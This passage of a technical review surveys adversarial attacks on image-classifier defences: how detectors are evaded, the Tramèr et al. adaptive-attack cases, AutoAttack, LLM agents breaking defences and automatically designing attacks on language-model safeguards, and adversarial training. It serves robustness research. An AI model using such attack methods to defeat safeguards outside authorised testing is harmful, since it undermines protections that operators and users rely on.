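The conflict in this example is realistic. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared the direction that fools the classifier with the direction that lowers one of their detector's two scores. The directions conflicted on 99.8% of 1,000 attacked images. The median cosine between them was −0.76, compared with −0.71 in the two-pixel example. A cosine of −1 would mean the directions were exactly opposite.

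### The four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues used both methods against detectors that leading conferences had published between 2019 and 2021 and nobody had yet broken.

The honeypot defence, also called the trapdoor defence, deliberately trains weaknesses into the classifier, so that certain small patterns push any image towards a given label. The defender records the network's activations when such a pattern is present. A gradient attack is supposed to find these patterns first, and the detector flags any input whose activations resemble the recorded ones. Dense layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations, much as Metzen and colleagues had done. The sensitivity inconsistency detector runs the image through both the original classifier and a second one that includes a wavelet transform, and flags the image if their predictions differ too much. The steganalysis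 detector uses statistics developed for finding messages hidden in images to detect unusual relations between neighbouring pixels.

An attack counts as successful in the table if the classifier gives the image a wrong label that was chosen at random and the detector accepts the image, with the detector's threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%. The budgets are $L_\infty$, and the designers' figures are for the smaller budget.

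| Detector | Images | Designers' figure | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 8/255 | Selective, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Dense layer analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 98.8% | not run | 100% | not run |

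A stricter threshold does not make the detectors reliable. At a false positive rate of 50%, where the system rejects half of all ordinary images, the orthogonal attack at 8/255 still succeeded 98% of the time against sensitivity inconsistency, 92% against the honeypots, 72% against dense layer analysis and 62% against steganalysis.

The evidence is best for the first two detectors, whose designers received the adversarial images and confirmed that the images worked. For sensitivity inconsistency, Bryniarski and colleagues used the designers' code and trained models. They had to rebuild the steganalysis detector, and their version used a small neural network as the final classifier and only the simpler of the original's two sets of statistics. Their result shows that a detector using the simpler statistics can be fooled, but doesn't establish that the published system fails.

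The table also doesn't isolate the effect of perturbation waste, because it compares the new attacks only with the designers' figures. A carefully tuned weighted sum, which the table doesn't include, might also have done well against the same detectors.

A weighted-sum attack beat the orthogonal attack on at least one detector. Yun and colleagues built a detector that tries to reconstruct a network's middle layers from its last one and checks whether small learned changes to the image upset the prediction. They fitted it on ordinary images only. Against standard attacks on CIFAR-10, it ranked adversarial images above clean ones at least 95% of the time. At 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, the orthogonal attack left 33.7% of the correctly classified images safe, while the weighted sum, with BPDA for the steps that block gradients, left only 21% to 23%, depending on $\lambda$.

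Bryniarski and colleagues discouraged others from applying their orthogonal attack blindly. In a later comparison table, Yun and colleagues credit dense layer analysis with 62.6% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.01, based on that attack. The selective attack, from the same 2021 paper, reduced the defence's accuracy to 17%.

Yun and colleagues report much better results when they combine their detector with an adversarially trained classifier. Under the weighted-sum attack, 93% of the correctly classified images stayed safe. They tried only three values of $\lambda$ and say that stronger attacks on the detector and repeated restarts remain to be tested, so 93% is a loose upper bound on robustness. To check for gradient masking, they also ran a gradient-free attack of 1,000 queries, which their detector with an ordinary classifier withstood on nearly 98% of images. But that attack used only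 the classifier's output and didn't try to evade the detector, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows about the detector.

### Training detectors on adaptive attacks

The obvious response is to train the detector on the attacks that defeat it, as Metzen and colleagues did with a simpler attack in 2017. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, did this with the orthogonal attack and called the method RADAR. For each batch of training images, they generated adversarial versions designed to fool both the classifier and the current detector, then trained the detector to separate these from the clean images. The classifier doesn't change, so its accuracy on clean images stays the same, except when the detector wrongly flags them.

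They tested six detectors on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 50 ImageNet classes. Before this training, the detectors recognised ordinary PGD images perfectly, but at a false positive rate of 5%, the orthogonal attack evaded them 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the other two datasets. After the training, the orthogonal and selective attacks succeeded at most 6% of the time, even with the usual perturbation limit doubled to 16/255.

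There is good reason to doubt that this measures real robustness. Lapid and colleagues trained on the orthogonal attack and tested with the same attack, its selective variant and ordinary PGD. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues had warned against testing with the attack used in training, because a defence can learn to make that attack fail, for instance by masking the model's gradients.

The results also contain one of the five warning signs, since attacks on the trained detectors generally succeeded less often as the budget grew. A larger budget permits every image that a smaller one does, so a competent attack cannot do worse with it. Lapid and colleagues interpret the trend as improved detection of larger changes. The detector may well work that way, but the trend also means that the attack kept making large, conspicuous changes when smaller ones would have worked better. Lapid and colleagues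 also report that the attacker's loss stopped falling after a few steps, at a far higher level than before training. Either a robust detector or a masked gradient would produce that pattern.

The same idea had more modest results in a test from November 2026. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the classifier fixed and trains a copy of it, the verifier, to give the right label to images that fool the original. The training images are also designed to fool the verifier as it learns. The system rejects an input if the verifier assigns too little probability to the label the classifier chose, with thresholds that reject about 5% of clean images.

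On CIFAR-10, an attack on both networks at 8/255 produced the chosen wrong label nearly every time, and the verifier accepted 57% of those images. Training on adaptive attacks helped, since the verifier accepted 99.8% without it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simpler detectors in the same way, and these accepted between 98% and 100%. Making the training images resemble the target class inside the network, the idea behind the paper's subtitle, did not help detection, since a verifier trained without it accepted only 51%.

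Two other $L_\infty$ attacks, neither used in training, gave almost the same acceptance rate. That is mildly reassuring, but all three attacks follow gradients of the same kind of loss, and Carlini and colleagues caution that running several nearly identical attacks adds little to running one.

An $L_2$ attack with a budget of 3.0 was far more damaging on CIFAR-10, where the verifier accepted 96% of its images. Part of the reason is that this budget is larger. An $L_\infty$ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image measures at most 1.74 under $L_2$, so the $L_2$ attacker could make every change available to the $L_\infty$ attacker and many more. On STL-10, whose photographs are 96 pixels square, the verifier accepted only 38% of the $L_2$ images, compared with 51% for the $L_\infty$ attack. This may be because an $L_2$ change of 3.0, spread evenly over an image of that size, alters each value by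 less than 5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

Attacks reportedly succeed against RADAR 0% to 6% of the time and against the verifier 57% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile, because both defences train on attacks designed to evade them and RADAR was tested with twice the $L_\infty$ budget. RADAR could be the better defence, since the networks and training methods differ, or it could have been tested with weaker attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not include RADAR among the detectors they attacked.

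## Whether adaptive attacks can be reduced to a standard procedure

If one standard attack worked well against every defence, results such as those for RADAR and the verifier would be directly comparable. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no such attack is possible, after breaking thirteen published defences by hand.

The designers of nearly all thirteen defences had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defences tested this way at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without working out what breaking the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen using only well-known techniques.

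They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they kept only one. All thirteen failed, and they reported on every defence they had selected. Because they did not choose at random, the result does not estimate how often published defences fail. The designers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

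"Broken" here means that accuracy fell well below what the designers reported, though not always to zero. Most of the thirteen defences left the model no more robust than a comparable undefended one.

### What the successful attacks had in common

Each of the new attacks was simpler than the one the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues started from plain gradient descent and added something only when that failed, because a simple attack that fails is much easier to diagnose. They describe six further themes:

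- **Attack the whole defence.** If gradients can pass through a component, the attack should include it. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its designers used BPDA, treating all of this as if it did nothing, and accuracy stayed at 35%. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions (EOT) reduced it to 15%.
- **Find the part that matters.** One defence, based on error-correcting codes, ended by taking the logarithm of an exponential. Mathematically this changes nothing, but it made the gradients numerically unstable. Without that step, the defence failed.
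- **Choose an objective that makes the attack easier.** Aiming at each wrong class in turn often works better than asking for any wrong label.
- **Check that the loss measures success.** A higher loss should always mean a better attack.
- **Vary the optimiser.** The k-winners-take-all network has a loss that jumps after tiny changes to the input, so the gradient at one point says little about its surroundings. Averaging over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image gave a usable direction, and accuracy fell from the claimed 13.1% to zero.
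- **Use a strong attack in adversarial training.** With adversarial training, k-winners-take-all had a claimed accuracy of 50%, which the same averaging reduced to 0.16%. Adversarial training without k-winners-take-all does far better than that. As with thermometer encoding, the training attack had been too weak.

### A loss that can rise without the attack succeeding

The fourth theme concerns inconsistent loss functions, which are a different problem from gradient masking. Under gradient masking, the attacker has a sensible goal but cannot find a way to reach it. If the loss is inconsistent, even a perfect optimiser may fail, because the input that maximises the loss need not be a successful attack.

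Yin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class. One version of their system labels an image with the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low. Their adaptive attack maximised a loss equal to the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 5 and two wrong classes score 3 and 1. Raising all three scores by 4 increases the loss from 3 to 7 without changing the label, while lowering the true class's score from 5 to 2 changes the label but leaves the loss at 3.

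Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective to the difference between one wrong class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Once the wrong class was ahead, the attack raised its score further to avoid rejection. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result, which reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37% at a false positive rate of 5%. In the other version of the system, an ordinary classifier picks the label and that class's detector checks it. A similar correction to the attack on that version reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

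Of the thirteen cases, this is the most uncomfortable for designers of defences. To Tramèr and colleagues, the designers seemed to have done everything right, and they had expected the defence to hold, but the otherwise careful test contained one badly chosen expression.

### A detector that adds noise

The detector in *The Odds are Odd*, by Roth and colleagues, compares a classifier's logits for an image with its logits for noisy copies of the same image. Let $k$ be the predicted class and $m_i(x) = Z(x)_k - Z(x)_i$ its lead over another class $i$. The detector rejects the image if, for any $i$, noise reduces this lead by more than a threshold:

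$$m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[m_i(x+\delta)\big] > \tau_{k,i},$$

where $\delta$ is random noise.

Suppose the detector rejects an image when noise lowers its lead by more than 2. A natural image's lead might fall from 6 to 5, so the image passes. The Carlini-Wagner attack barely moves an image into the wrong class, so the lead might be only 0.1. Noise might lower it to −3, a drop of 3.1 that returns the image to its original class. PGD pushes an image far into the wrong class, so the lead might be 30 and fall to 20, a drop of 10. The detector rejects the Carlini-Wagner image because noise easily changes its label, and the PGD image because its lead is abnormally large.

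Roth and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that combined PGD with averaging over noisy copies, which makes the wrong label survive noise. But PGD still maximized the lead. In the example, the lead might fall from 30 to 25, and a difference of 5 is still too large. They reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

An attacker needs an image whose lead is ordinary and survives noise about as well as a natural image's does. Tramèr and colleagues got there by copying a natural image. They picked an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

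$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

If the original image shows a cat and $x_t$ shows a dog, the altered cat image gets almost the same logits as the dog image. The classifier mislabels the cat as a dog, with the confidence it usually has for real dogs.

This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A more elaborate version of the detector, with ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. It probably did worse because each of its tests has to be more lenient to keep the overall false positive rate fixed. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the matching objective over noisy copies, and detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flags natural images. The detector's designers had used the same averaging, but with the wrong objective.

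The technique is called feature matching, and it also works on inner layers. The attacker picks a layer and makes its activations for the altered image match those of a natural image from another class. If the match is exact, the network's later computations are the same for both images, and so is the score of any detector that uses only those layers. The attacker doesn't have to understand the detector. But a detector can use whatever the match leaves out, such as the pixels, earlier layers or, in this case, the network's response to noise.

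Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work that found it hard to match logits in this way when the classifier was adversarially trained. They leave open how well the noise detector would work with such a classifier.

### A detector that attacks its own input

Hu and colleagues, in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, built a detector based on two properties of natural images. A natural image usually keeps its label under random noise, but a few steps of a gradient attack are enough to change it. The detector rejects an input if noise changes the class probabilities too much, or if an attack on the input needs too many steps to succeed.

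The two tests complement each other. An adversarial example close to the decision boundary tends to fail the noise test. One far inside the wrong class passes the noise test but fails the other because it is too hard to attack.

Their adaptive attack summed four losses. The first rewarded a wrong label, the second rewarded stability under noise, and the last two, which needed BPDA, rewarded being easy to attack again. Only the first had an adjustable weight, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that it dominated the sum, so that the other three hardly affected the result.

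The published results also showed that, at a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with a loss based on logits. This was suspicious because the two success rates usually differ by a few percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that this version of $L_\infty$ PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign. The cross-entropy gradient is tiny when a network is confident, so the attack hardly changed the image.

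The detector used the same code to count steps. Hu and colleagues said they had left out the sign deliberately, but the step count is supposed to approximate the distance to the decision boundary, and it does so poorly without the sign. Tramèr and colleagues think the standard version, with the sign, would probably have made a better detector.

They dropped the four-part loss entirely. Their attack has two stages:

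1. Run 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get an adversarial image $x'$ with high confidence in a wrong class.
2. Search the straight line between the original and $x'$ for a point that passes both of the detector's tests.

Every point on the line is within the budget because it mixes the original with an image already within the budget. Near $x'$, the image is stable under noise but too far from the boundary. Nearer the original, it gets closer to the boundary but eventually becomes unstable. In between, there is often a stretch where the image passes both tests. Trying 1,000 evenly spaced points took several minutes per image and sometimes missed this narrow stretch. Binary search fixed both problems. If the midpoint is too far from the boundary, the search moves towards the original, and if it is too unstable, the search moves back towards $x'$. If the midpoint fails both tests, the attacker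 starts again from a new $x'$.

The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images. The attack never differentiates the detector, but it depends on someone noticing that moving an input along a single line makes one of the two tests easier to pass and the other harder.

### The argument against automation

From cases like these, Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people must design adaptive attacks by hand, and that no automated tool, "no matter how sophisticated", will ever evaluate defences comprehensively. They support this with an informal "no free lunch" principle that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

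The principle is convincing for an attack fixed before the defence exists, because a defender can train against it, mask the gradients it relies on, or accidentally break its code. RADAR may be an example.

The principle doesn't establish that adaptive attacks require people. A program that analyses a defence, identifies a possible weak point and writes a new attack is not a fixed attack in this sense. Somebody could presumably build a defence that it fails to break, but the same is true of any human expert. Whether such a program can design effective adaptive attacks is an empirical question, and the best tool available in 2020 was much less flexible.

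### AutoAttack

That tool was AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that would give the same answer whoever ran it, because even designers who tried to follow the published guidelines were getting their evaluations wrong. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss;
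- Auto-PGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also aimed at nine classes;
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps what works, using 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget, enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image so far.

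The new loss deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose the logits are 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all three by 100 changes no prediction, but the softmax outputs become so extreme that the computer rounds them to 1, 0 and 0, and the gradient becomes zero. On one published CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found zeros in almost every entry of the gradient, and PGD worked much better after they divided the logits by a constant. Their difference of logits ratio is

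$$-\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}},$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example it is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a targeted version with a slightly different denominator.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) summarises the results of testing 49 deterministic defences with AutoAttack. Accuracy was lower than the designers had reported for all but one defence, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which also uses it.

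Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the ultimate attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that it had been applied to four of the thirteen defences they studied, and that in two cases it only partly succeeded while their own attacks succeeded completely.

A standard attack procedure suits detectors badly because it searches only for images that the classifier labels wrongly. If the tester runs it on the classifier alone, the detector may catch most of the resulting images, which makes the defence look strong. If the tester treats rejection as an extra class, the defence looks weak because an image that the detector correctly rejects counts as a successful attack. Neither result measures how well the detector protects the classifier.

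Randomised defences can also make an attack look weaker or stronger than it is. Croce and Hein tested some, but a standard Auto-PGD step relies on a single random draw unless the tester adds averaging, so the attack can look too weak. Repeated queries can make it look too strong. One of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier, mislabelled even unaltered images on 5% to 10% of runs. At 5%, someone who submits the same image 100 times has a 99.4% chance of at least one error. Before running any tool on such a model, the tester has to decide whether a single chance error counts as a successful attack.

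### Searching for the attack

The next step was to let a program choose the attack. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, observed that experts build adaptive attacks largely from reusable parts, and wrote a program that searches through combinations of them. On ten of the 24 defences they tested, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used a similar idea to assemble sets of attacks automatically from parts that included AutoAttack's components.

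Both results weaken the 2020 claim somewhat. Tramèr and colleagues had said that the necessary techniques already existed but designers were applying them badly, a problem that a search over known techniques might solve. But a search can find only attacks that can be built from its components. It could find that breaking a defence takes more steps or a different loss, but it would find the line search used against Hu and colleagues' detector only if someone had already included line searches.

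### Language models as attackers

A language model that can write code has no such fixed list of parts. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can do the researcher's job of breaking defences. An agent is a program in which a language model writes code, runs it and decides what to do next. It receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST), and has to produce an adversarial version of each image. Scoring requires no judgement, since it only involves running the defence on the altered images and counting the correct labels. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

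To find defences, Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers and filtered them down to 211 that definitely proposed a defence, had public code and were different enough from one another. Most of the code would not run even after several hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which reimplement published defences in code that is short and easy to analyse.

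Models given only the paper and code broke none of the defences, even with eight attempts. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the defence running, makes it differentiable, tries the fast gradient sign method, and extends that to projected gradient descent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did best on research code in the first version of the paper, the agent got 31 of the 51 research defences running, made 22 differentiable, completed the fast gradient sign attack on 13 and broke 11.

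The table combines those first results, from March 2025, with results from the final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), from July. The last row pools the results of several agents.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

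Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 look almost equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. Skill on clean teaching code is evidently a poor predictor of skill on the code researchers publish.

Some of the difficulty came from outdated software rather than from adversarial examples. In the March tests, no agent broke any of the sixteen research defences that used an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. The agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

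Other failures bear directly on the 2020 claim. When a defence masked its gradients, the agents could take steps but made no progress, and they never found the right fix. In one case, an agent wrapped an awkward component in a custom gradient that just returned the sum of the input pixels, which ran without error but was useless for an attack. The agents could not diagnose why gradients were uninformative, which is the main skill that Tramèr and colleagues had demonstrated.

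The benchmark includes six of their thirteen defences. In March 2025, the agents broke two of these, k-winners-take-all and mixup inference. They failed on the other four, including the detector by Hu and colleagues, where they reduced accuracy only from 49% to 36%. Five years earlier, human researchers had published attacks on all six. Those attacks may well have been in the models' training data, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate, because the agent still had to turn the weakness into working code.

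The scores also slightly understate the agents' ability, because several of the research defences are forms of adversarial training, which makes networks more robust. The network by Mądry and colleagues kept just over half of its clean accuracy under their strongest attack, so it would count as unbroken against that attack. Even an agent that made no mistakes would probably score well below 100%.

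### Since 2025

These are still the latest scores on the benchmark, but they are a poor guide to current agents. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model released in April 2026 as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". That judgement concerns conventional software, but many of the 2025 failures came from old libraries and messy code, which general programming skill should help with.

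Attacks on language models provide closer evidence. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with a library of more than 30 known attacks repeatedly proposed, coded and tested new ones without human help, and produced algorithms that outperformed all the originals. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants designed adaptive attacks in the 2020 sense by reading the code of three published defences, working out their hidden assumptions and writing attacks to exploit them. This raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

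It is uncertain how much of this carries over to image defences. The agents in *Claudini* did significantly worse without the library, so they were mostly building on human ideas, but by their own account so were Tramèr and colleagues. Current agents would probably do much better than 37% if they were run on AutoAdvExBench again. It is harder to guess whether they would find something like the line search on a defence that nobody had broken before.

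The claim that people must design adaptive attacks by hand therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2020, and may already be false for many defences. The objection to a standard procedure still applies, because designers who know which tool will test their defence can tune the defence until that tool fails, even if the tool is an agent. At the 2025 prices of $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, designers have little reason not to run an agent, but its failure to break a defence does not measure the defence's robustness.

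## Defences that try to give the right label, and how robust they are now

A detector has to compete with classifiers that label attacked images correctly. On CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the best such classifier uses adversarial training and correctly labels 93.7% of unmodified images and about 74% of attacked ones, without rejecting any. Certified defences score lower but come with a proof of robustness. Purification is meant to clean the image before an ordinary classifier labels it.

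### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replace each training image with the worst version that an attacker could make of it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on a network with fixed weights, and the outer minimum is training. If the value of the whole expression were close to zero, the loss would be small even for the worst permitted perturbation, so almost none could fool the network.

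On CIFAR-10, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.
3. Compute the network's loss on the attacked images, using the original, correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce that loss, then discard the attacked images.

Suppose a photograph of a cat has a loss of 0.2 and the attack raises it to 2.5. Training then updates the weights to reduce the higher loss. The next time the photograph comes up, the attack computes a new perturbation against the updated network, so the network cannot simply memorise one set of perturbations.

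Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring this dependence when the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

Adversarial training has to use a strong attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method at large budgets, the network learned to correctly classify the narrow set of images this attack produces but had no robustness to PGD. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar result for text classifiers. Training against a weak attack that tries random tokens never brought a stronger attack's success rate down to the 10% target, whatever the size of the model.

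The network also has to be large, because separating whole boxes around the training images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. Some of the small networks assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

In 2017, the method reached robust accuracies of 89% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and 46% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered clean accuracy from 99.2% to 98.8% on MNIST and from 95.2% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10.

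### The best current results

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack and lists a lower accuracy if someone finds a better attack. The table combines its CIFAR entries with the top ImageNet entry as listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The CIFAR-10 entries are as of April 2026. All perturbation budgets use the $L_\infty$ norm. The numbers in names such as WideResNet-94-16 are the network's depth and width.

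| Images | Budget | Network | Parameters | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | about 46 million | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 300 million synthetic | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |
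| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million synthetic | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | about 200 million | probably none | 78.8% | 62.1% |

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are sorted into 100 classes, and robust accuracy on them is far lower. The ImageNet figure looks better relative to the others because its perturbation budget is half as large.

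Bunzel's ImageNet figure of 62.1% may also be too high, because it was measured with AutoAttack, which overstated the robustness of three other networks with MeanSparse. MeanSparse is an add-on for an adversarially trained network that suppresses small variations of its internal features around their average. On CIFAR-10, it appeared to raise the record from 73.7% to 75.3%, but an attack with BPDA then brought the result down to 73.1%, slightly below the network without the add-on. The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 network and with one on CIFAR-100.

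The top CIFAR-10 result dates from 2024, and the October 2026 review *Lipschitz Thinking* still lists it as the best. According to Bunzel, the newest models on RobustBench are also from 2024, so results may have stalled partly because fewer people are submitting models.

### Where the gains came from

RobustBench contains several pairs of entries that differ in few respects, and these give a rough idea of what helped.

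Additional training data improved robust accuracy the most. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 that reached 65.9% robust accuracy with additional images and 57.1% without them. Later work used synthetic images instead, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. The best RobustBench entry that used neither kind of image still reaches only 58.1%.

Gowal and colleagues trained three networks on 100 million synthetic images in 2021, and the larger networks were more robust. A small ResNet-18 reached 58.5% robust accuracy, a WideResNet-28-10 63.4% and a WideResNet-70-16 66.1%.

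The quality of the synthetic images matters too. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used the same large architecture with half as many synthetic images and reached 70.7%. Its images came from newer diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in small steps, though other parts of the training may also have differed. Redesigning the architecture then added only 0.4 percentage points.

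Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured these effects together. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from seven generator settings of different quality. They then fitted the formula

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

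where $L$ is the loss, which mixes performance on clean and attacked images, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Worse images raise $B$ and $E$.

With good synthetic data, the best use of ten times more computation is to make both the network and the dataset about three times larger. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its dataset. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images and gained about one percentage point. Their record of 73.7% took more computation, over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

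Scaling up without adversarial training improves robustness much less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models, including the widely used CLIP and DINOv2. Ten times more training data was associated with a 3.2% lower attack success rate, and a model ten times larger with a 13.4% lower rate. Data quality and the training objective mattered more than data quantity or model size.

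### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, nearly a billion times what their best network used. They estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

The extrapolation spans nine orders of magnitude and rests on one family of networks and one training recipe, so it deserves little trust by itself. But Bartoldson and colleagues also tested how well people and GPT-4 could label the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the originals. On average, the people got about 64% of the attacked images right, and GPT-4 got 44%. Each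 person did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions than on the originals.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. Some of these showed no recognisable object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class.

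A change of 8/255 can alter the true class of at least some CIFAR-10 images, although it is assumed not to. This became noticeable only once networks were fairly robust, because attacks on robust networks tend to change what the picture shows, while faint-looking noise can be enough to fool an ordinary one.

Assuming the people would have labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The study was small and done by people who knew its purpose, and the agreement could be partly luck. The images were also made to fool the network, not the people.

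Invalid images also explain only part of the shortfall. Without them, the best network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, while estimated human accuracy rises to 96.5%. More than 70% of the network's failures were on images that somebody could still label.

### Randomised smoothing

All the robust accuracies so far are upper bounds. Certified defences prove lower bounds, one image at a time.

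Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a certified classifier from any ordinary one. Take a classifier $f$, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, and return the label that $f$ gives most often. If $p_A$ is the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up, no change with an $L_2$ size below

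$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies "dog". Then with 99.9% confidence, $p_A$ is at least 0.90. All other labels together have a probability of at most 0.10, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28. The radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

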